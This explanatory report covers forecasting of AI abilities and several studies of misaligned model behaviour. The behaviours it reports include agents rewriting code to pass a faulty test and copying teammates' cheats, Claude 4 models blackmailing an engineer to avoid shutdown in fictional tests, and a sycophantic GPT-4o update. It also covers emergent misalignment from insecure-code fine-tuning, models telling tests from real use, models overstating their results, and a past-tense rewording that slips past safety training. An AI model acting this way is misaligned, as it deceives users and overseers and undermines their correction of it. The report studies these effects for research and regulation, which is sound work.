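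These results are good, but the errors are small partly because many scores vary little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the earlier runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. The network also needs the first 20% of a training run to predict the rest, so developers cannot use it to forecast a model's abilities before training starts.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated what score a developer could hope to reach with a given amount of compute. Using results for thousands of models on six tests, they drew a curve for each test that about 98% of models at any level of compute should score below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve is at 83% for a test of following instructions and 54% for a test of hard competition mathematics.

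Zhang and colleagues then drew the curve from one period's models and checked it against models evaluated in the next three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up over time as the same compute produced more ability than before, which is a problem for laws that single out models by their compute. Zhang and colleagues also checked their forecasts only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work for a model larger than any before it.

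Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data tend to have equal abilities if they have equal perplexity, even if they differ in size or design. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

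This helps a developer choose between two designs, because the one that reaches a given loss with less compute should also reach the accompanying abilities with less compute. But somebody still has to train a model to that loss and test it to find out what those abilities are. The rule also has exceptions. Which of Zhao and colleagues' models could take a multiple-choice test could not be predicted from the training loss.

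Forecasts of the loss itself can fail when they extend far beyond the data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues repeatedly fitted the scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, using a different sample of 128 runs each time. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each fit gave a different value for c. The results also depended on how well the small models were tuned. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, they found no scaling law, while 256 combinations gave an accurate one. OpenAI made predictable scaling a major focus of the GPT-4 project, so a developer that puts in less effort should not expect to match its forecast across a factor of 10,000.

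### Watching for an ability inside the network

A forecaster can also look inside the network for early signs of an ability. In Baherwani and colleagues' work, copying depended partly on an attention head that focused on the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the appearance of this kind of head as a warning that the ability to copy would emerge.

Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The order in which the models formed the precursor almost exactly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. An alarm based on the precursor went off a median of 975 training steps before the models learned to copy, or about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on the training loss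 ranked the models equally well but went off only 50 steps before.

The achievement is a little smaller than the correlation suggests, because all 30 models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A constant guess of step 6,525 would never have missed by more than 875 steps. Howe's forecasts were more precise, with windows about 300 steps wide. Howe also fixed the rule before testing it on 20 new models in two different set-ups, and 19 of those forecasts were right.

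Howe then tried to make the method fail by designing a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The precursor still appeared in each of 10 models that could not learn to copy, causing a false alarm every time. Combining the precursor with an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The ratio between the two was more stable than the number of steps separating them, and the ability arrived at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off.

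Howe does not claim that the method is ready for the largest models. It covers one ability in two-layer networks, and researchers already knew that ability's precursor. They know of no precursor for most of the abilities that would worry a regulator. A company that trains a single large model also has no repeated runs to calibrate an alarm, and no runs with the ability blocked to show how often the alarm would go off falsely.

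### Expert expectations and events

People also forecast by judgement, and some well-informed forecasts have been badly wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Kolt and colleagues report that earlier models had solved 2% of them, and that OpenAI's o3 then solved over 25%.

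By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In September 2026, less than two years after FrontierMath appeared, OpenAI's model announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the collection. Epoch AI has since built a test from 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

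Progress on unsolved problems was faster still. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a whole year, so a forecaster extrapolating from it would have expected two in six months. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

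Low scores can be just as misleading as expert judgement. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher by using fewer moves. People could solve every game, while leading AI models scored below 1% in March 2026.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, in which a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their reasoning between requests, and on that set-up it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted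 by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Changing the set-up raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 37 points, while changing the model raised the score on the standard set-up by less than 8. A forecast based only on the model and its training can therefore be far off about what people will be able to do with the model.

Experts' expectations can also be too high. Two models of the same generation did worse at AI research than the mathematics results might have suggested. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

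Overall rankings hide differences in ability between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that September's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's general index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering. Someone who had correctly forecast the model's general level could still have been wrong about either subject.

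These cases are not a fair sample, because people remember the forecasts that failed. But they show errors in both directions, so a regulator cannot correct expert estimates by moving every date in the same direction.

### What a regulator can get from a forecast

The amount of warning depends heavily on what somebody is trying to predict.

| What someone wants to know | How far ahead researchers have predicted it | What the prediction needs |
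|---|---|---|
| Training loss | From models with a ten-thousandth of the compute | Consistent methods and well-tuned small runs |
| Success on problems that small models sometimes solve | From models with a thousandth of the compute | Many attempts at each problem |
| Scores on established tests | From the first 20% of the training run | Records of many similar runs |
| The best score to expect from a given amount of compute | About three months | Training methods that change slowly |
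| When a particular ability will arrive | For the last sixth or so of the wait, in small models | A known precursor inside the network |
| Abilities that nobody has thought to test | Nobody has done it | |

The first row is useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a training run. An official deciding whether a model is safe to release instead needs an estimate of the chance that it will cross a particular danger threshold, such as completing the simulated network attack in AISI's test. The estimate should assume the most capable set-up that users could build around the model.

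A forecaster's average error is a poor guide to the chance of missing a sudden jump in ability. If a forecaster is off by two points on 65 tasks and misses a 60-point jump on one more, the average error is still under three points, but an official would care mostly about the missed jump. A regulator would need a record of how often abilities arrived without warning. Companies would therefore have to write down their predictions before training, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. They would also have to share the results of their small training runs, because outsiders cannot reproduce the forecasts without them.

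The timing limits what officials can do with a warning. If a training run lasts three months, a forecast made after the first 20% leaves about ten weeks before training ends, which is enough time to arrange specialist tests and prepare safeguards but not to write legislation. All of these methods also require somebody to have already named the test or ability to forecast. Nobody could have used a scaling curve to foresee that language models could predict which defendants would reoffend until Ganguli and colleagues thought to ask the models to do so.

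## Why does training produce behaviour that nobody asked for?

Forecasts of test scores cover what a model can do but not what it tends to do. A model that can write secure code may still write insecure code, and one that can give frank advice may flatter the user instead. Developers shape these tendencies mostly through fine-tuning and rewards, which change weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Training on one kind of answer can therefore change the model's answers on subjects the training did not cover.

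### Bad code and worse advice

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect of this kind, which the researchers first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without explanation or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had expected.

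Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs, and that a user tired of their husband hire a hitman. About 20% of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers used GPT-4o itself to score the answers for harm, and left out incoherent ones. They call this result emergent misalignment, using "misalignment" to mean behaviour that conflicts with what people want from a model. Eight chosen questions can show that the behaviour exists, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it, and the researchers warn that their tests may not predict harm in practice.

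Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples explicitly asked for flaws, for a purpose such as teaching. Since the code was identical, something else in the examples must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest it was the assistant's apparent intent, because supplying flawed code is helpful when the user requests it but harmful when the user does not know about the flaws.

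The study also tested models that had been through "jailbreak" fine-tuning, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied, but they did not show the same broad tendency to give harmful answers to innocent questions. The models trained on insecure code did show this tendency, but they still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who checked safety only by counting refusals could have judged them safe.

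Harmful training data can be hard to spot. In another experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the nearly 15,000 resulting sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. Fine-tuning on sequences produced without the evil instruction had almost no such effect. Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%.

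The effect is generally stronger in more capable models. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, while the rate for GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, was about 50%. But another team produced it in models as small as half a billion parameters, so there is no obvious size below which a developer can ignore it.

Qi and colleagues had already warned in 2024, in a paper that Betley and colleagues cite, that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety "even when users do not intend to", so a careful company had reason to retest a model after fine-tuning it. The breadth of the change was harder to predict. In a preregistered survey, meaning one whose plan the researchers had fixed beforehand, AI safety experts failed to predict that training on a narrow harmful task would cause broader misalignment, according to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It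 Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post about later research on the effect. That account is second-hand, but Betley and colleagues also write that their findings surprised researchers in the field.

Companies often fine-tune models for narrow jobs. A regulator who had approved the original GPT-4o could not have assumed that the approval was still valid after someone fine-tuned the model on 6,000 examples of code.

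### Why the lesson spreads

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes this effect of fine-tuning as an erosion of the model's safety training, which exposes the behaviour underneath. Betley and colleagues have evidence that erosion cannot be the whole explanation, because they also fine-tuned a base model, which had not been through safety training. It answered every question with code, so they had to put their questions inside a small web program. The base model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers at a high rate, unlike the one trained on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers fit two categories. For example, a script that displayed the words "join my cult" was both insecure code and a strange message to show a user.

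Several teams looked for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations at one layer form a list, h. Researchers can compare the lists from harmful and harmless answers and find a direction, v, that separates them. Adding a multiple of v to h makes harmful answers more likely. If v has length one, subtracting (h·v)v removes the part of h along that direction, and the model misbehaves less. Betley and colleagues, in their review of later work, report that Soligo and colleagues found a "misalignment direction" in 2025 that they could remove in this way.

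The same review describes a 2025 finding by Wang and colleagues that helps explain what such a direction might represent. They used a tool that splits activations into simpler features, and found that training on insecure code strengthened one they called a "toxic persona". This feature then became active when users asked about other subjects. To predict text from across the internet, a model has to learn how different kinds of people write, including cruel and dishonest ones. On this account, fine-tuning only has to make a character the model can already imitate more likely to appear, without teaching it anything new about hitmen.

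Training strengthens a whole character even though a narrow habit would also fit the examples. The flawed code in them is consistent with either a habit of writing flawed code or a general habit of harming users. Fine-tuning makes that code more probable through whatever change in the weights lowers the loss most easily. The research that Intelligibberish summarises found that general misalignment reached a lower loss than the narrow version and was less sensitive to disturbance. Separate fine-tuning runs also produced the same internal representation of general misalignment. The 6,000 examples contain no questions about husbands, so the training loss does not show that the answers to such questions have changed.

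Research on reward hacking suggests the same. A model reward-hacks when it earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to do this during training also became misaligned in other ways. They prevented this wider effect by adding a single line to the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. In a passage quoted in mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), they hypothesise that the model had learned from its pre-training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the added line breaks this association.

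The blog argues that a fix that depends on the wording of a prompt is not a real fix. That may be right as engineering, since the model still cheats, but the result is useful evidence about the cause because it matches the experiment in which users asked for insecure code. In each experiment, the model learned the same act under different prompts, and bad behaviour spread only when the act implied something bad about whoever was doing it.

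Emergent misalignment is easier to reverse than to predict. Wang and colleagues found that at least 75% of the training examples had to be insecure code before the effect appeared. Brief further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the effect, even when those examples came from a different subject. Stopping the original fine-tuning early is less promising. Betley and colleagues followed an open model through training and found that its harmful answers began to increase while it was still improving at the coding task. Stopping early enough to prevent that increase would have left the model with only part of the coding skill it was being trained for.

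### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Unlike the insecure-code experiments, which were deliberate, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o changed the model's general behaviour by accident. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which it said 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. As well as flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

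In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI rates each of the model's responses using several weighted reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, the engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed the model's use of memory and its data. Each change had looked beneficial when they tried it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

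An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6. Two new signals each score the honest reply at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9.

| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal 100% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
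| Main signal 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.64 | 0.72 |

If an engineer tested either new signal alone, the honest reply would still score higher. With both in place, the flattering reply scores higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery in every conversation with scores like these.

OpenAI offered its explanation as an early assessment. The thumbs-up signal is the best-supported part, since the company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The role of memory is less certain, because OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

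OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

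OpenAI had to choose between its metrics and the testers' impressions, and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on the thumbs-up buttons that had helped train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice is good.

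By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This case is much weaker evidence than insecure code that emergent behaviour cannot be foreseen. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues had published a paper on sycophancy in language models in 2023. Perhaps nobody predicted that this particular mixture of rewards would produce it, but a rule requiring OpenAI to test for the faults named in its own Model Spec would not have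 depended on that prediction. The company has since promised to include sycophancy in its release tests and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when A/B results are good.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Some of a model's habits depend on the other models it works with. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which use software tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and they put agents into teams that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, using 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, each a single session of a model.

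Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

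Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions. Software marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated.

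Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Those cheats came from live teammates, so a problem that encouraged cheating might have increased both the cheats in the file and the cheating that followed. Vaid therefore controlled what the file contained. With a single accepted cheat in the file, GPT-4.1 agents cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra agents 58% instead of 17%.

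Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file also cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label may work as permission, and that agents can also get a method from the file, which contains working code for a test that no honest program can pass. The label clearly matters, since agents copied the identical cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted. Permission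 cannot explain why so many agents copied rejected cheats, so the method probably matters too.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, other planted agents were honest, and no submission carried a label. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents instead posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. The timing of warnings mattered in the smaller teams, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted.

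These models' weights never changed, so the cheating came from the setting rather than from new training. It carried over only partly to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% for agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

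Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* suggests that cheating can start without being planted. It reports that one of the agents working on mathematical proofs discovered a way to fool the proof-checking software. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones and used them.

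Anyone who thought to study groups could have predicted group cheating. People break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval. Vaid started from research on this and predicted, before the experiments, that acceptance of cheating would lead models to copy it. The test that produced the 7% figure had GPT-5.6 Luna working alone, so it would not have revealed group cheating.

### Teaching good habits the same way

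Training with insecure code, thumbs-up ratings and an "accepted" label each changed more of a model's behaviour than the act being trained. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, and Anthropic has tried to make use of that. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model act through software tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on how AIs behave in the pre-training text about them, much of which is science fiction. In one of the tests, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

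The researchers tried the obvious remedy and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resists a temptation much like those in the tests. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

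They then matched that result with 3 million tokens of different material. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why), the rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

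Another drawback of training directly on the dilemmas was that it improved scores on those tests without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the model safer than it was.

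These results come from a company's tests of its own older models, and a blackmail rate of 19% is far from a solution. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was less optimistic in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now treats predicting the effects of training as part of present-day safety work.

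Developers cannot yet predict how far a model will generalise from its training examples. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of flawed code changed its answers about marriage, while training Claude on 10,000 examples of resisting temptation only modestly changed how it responded to very similar temptations. The models and tests differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that neither the amount of training data nor its similarity to the intended behaviour reliably predicts what a model will learn.

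## Can tests before release find what forecasts missed?

Developers who cannot predict what training will produce can still test the model before release. Policymakers from the European Union to New York City have called for audits, impact assessments or risk assessments of AI systems, as *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* describes. Testers can work without knowing why a model behaves as it does, but they have to choose what to look for. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery because none of the tests it used to decide whether to release the model measured flattery.

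### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers are looking for one particular failure, such as usable instructions for making a poison. They send the model n requests and it never fails. If the model fails each time with probability p, independently, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails often would be unlikely to produce one, so statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

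(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still fail 3 times in every 10,000 uses. If people use it 100 million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day.

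| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. Whether 30,000 failures a day would be tolerable depends on their severity, since bad recipes on that scale would be a nuisance but giving 30,000 people working instructions for a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. To lower the limit to one failure a day, testers would need 300 million trials without a failure, equal to three days of the product's use.

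The limit also holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of what users will send. A model that refused ten thousand requests in the present tense might still answer similar requests in the past tense, a rewording researchers have used to get round safety training. Sampling is easier for older products. A bank can hold back some of its records of past loans and use them to test a default-prediction model on the job it will do. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that a general-purpose model has no single job, so testers write questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, and these questions often have little in common with what people use the model for.

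The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current tests often fail to anticipate real-world performance, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Sometimes test conditions differ from real ones or scores are inflated. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) explains that a score may be untrustworthy because the model saw the questions during training or the answer key contains mistakes, among other reasons. Changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. Models also cheat on tests, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

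### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that nearly failed a test and one that was never close to failing both end up with a clean record. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the near misses by measuring, for each request, the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. They did not have to wait for the output to appear, because the probability of any particular sentence is the product of the probabilities the model gives to its successive tokens.

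Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let p now stand for the highest probability among n requests. Jones and colleagues found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They had reason to expect this from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. In the invented example below, the factor is one half.

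| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest probability of a harmful answer (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 18% |

A tester who sent 1,000 requests and read one answer to each would almost certainly see no failure. But the first two rows are enough to predict the last row, where somebody has found a request that produces the failure about one time in six.

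Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, using requests written by another model for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled requests instead of only the ten most dangerous. Forecasts that are too low are the worse error because they make a model look safer than it is.

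The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. The researchers had a Claude model generate 100,000 system prompts like those a business might use to set up a sales or medical assistant. They then gave the model being tested multiple-choice questions under these prompts, with one answer to each question that meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

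Small risks also add up across many requests. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single request reliably produced a harmful answer, so a developer cannot remove it by blocking one bad prompt.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The forecast is still more informative than a clean record, because the 3/n rule gives the same limit for every model that passes the same number of trials. A more serious weakness is that the test requests and the later requests came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of requests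 that popular models receive. Like forecasts of test scores, the method works only for something somebody has already named, in this case the substances.

### What testers fail to draw out

One success proves that a model can do a task, but repeated failures may mean only that the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time.

The time a model gets to work on a task affects its score more than testers used to think. Most tests limit the number of tokens a model can use on a task, which keeps costs down. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that scores rose when researchers raised those limits. About 8% of the institute's smaller cyber tasks required at least 10 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million, so if AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have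 concluded that no model could finish it.

AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Measured progress over the past year was also about 60% faster with the larger limit, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded that rate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

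More tokens do not always help. On a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within the usual token limit. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Hacking is that kind of task, so a low score on a test with a low token limit is weak evidence that a model cannot hack.

Once a model is on the market, its users can go beyond what the testers tried by paying for more tokens, connecting it to new tools or fine-tuning it. A change of set-up alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score on puzzle games by about 37 points. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* argues that such changes are so varied that testing only a few is a poor guide to the rest. Fine-tuning can also undo a safeguard that worked in testing. In October 2026 AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training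 data was an effective safeguard for protein models that anyone can download and retrain, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

Developers change their models too. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI reported that a later version with the same name finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. An approval that refers to a product by name could therefore cover a model that nobody tested.

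Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, show how much a test can reveal and how quickly it can go out of date. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, but under generous conditions. The network had a deliberately planted attack route, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access and could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

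Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model's security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. They are a good example of an unintended ability. But they are easier to explain than bad marriage advice from a model trained on insecure code, because a programmer who is good at finding mistakes in software already has much of what a hacker needs.

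AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI applied many standard defensive practices and planted no route for attackers. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help on every completed run, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

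GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

Both models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. Twelve successes are more than enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra has the ability. They give a less precise estimate of its reliability, since the equation used for clean records, with n = 12, allows a failure rate of up to 22%.

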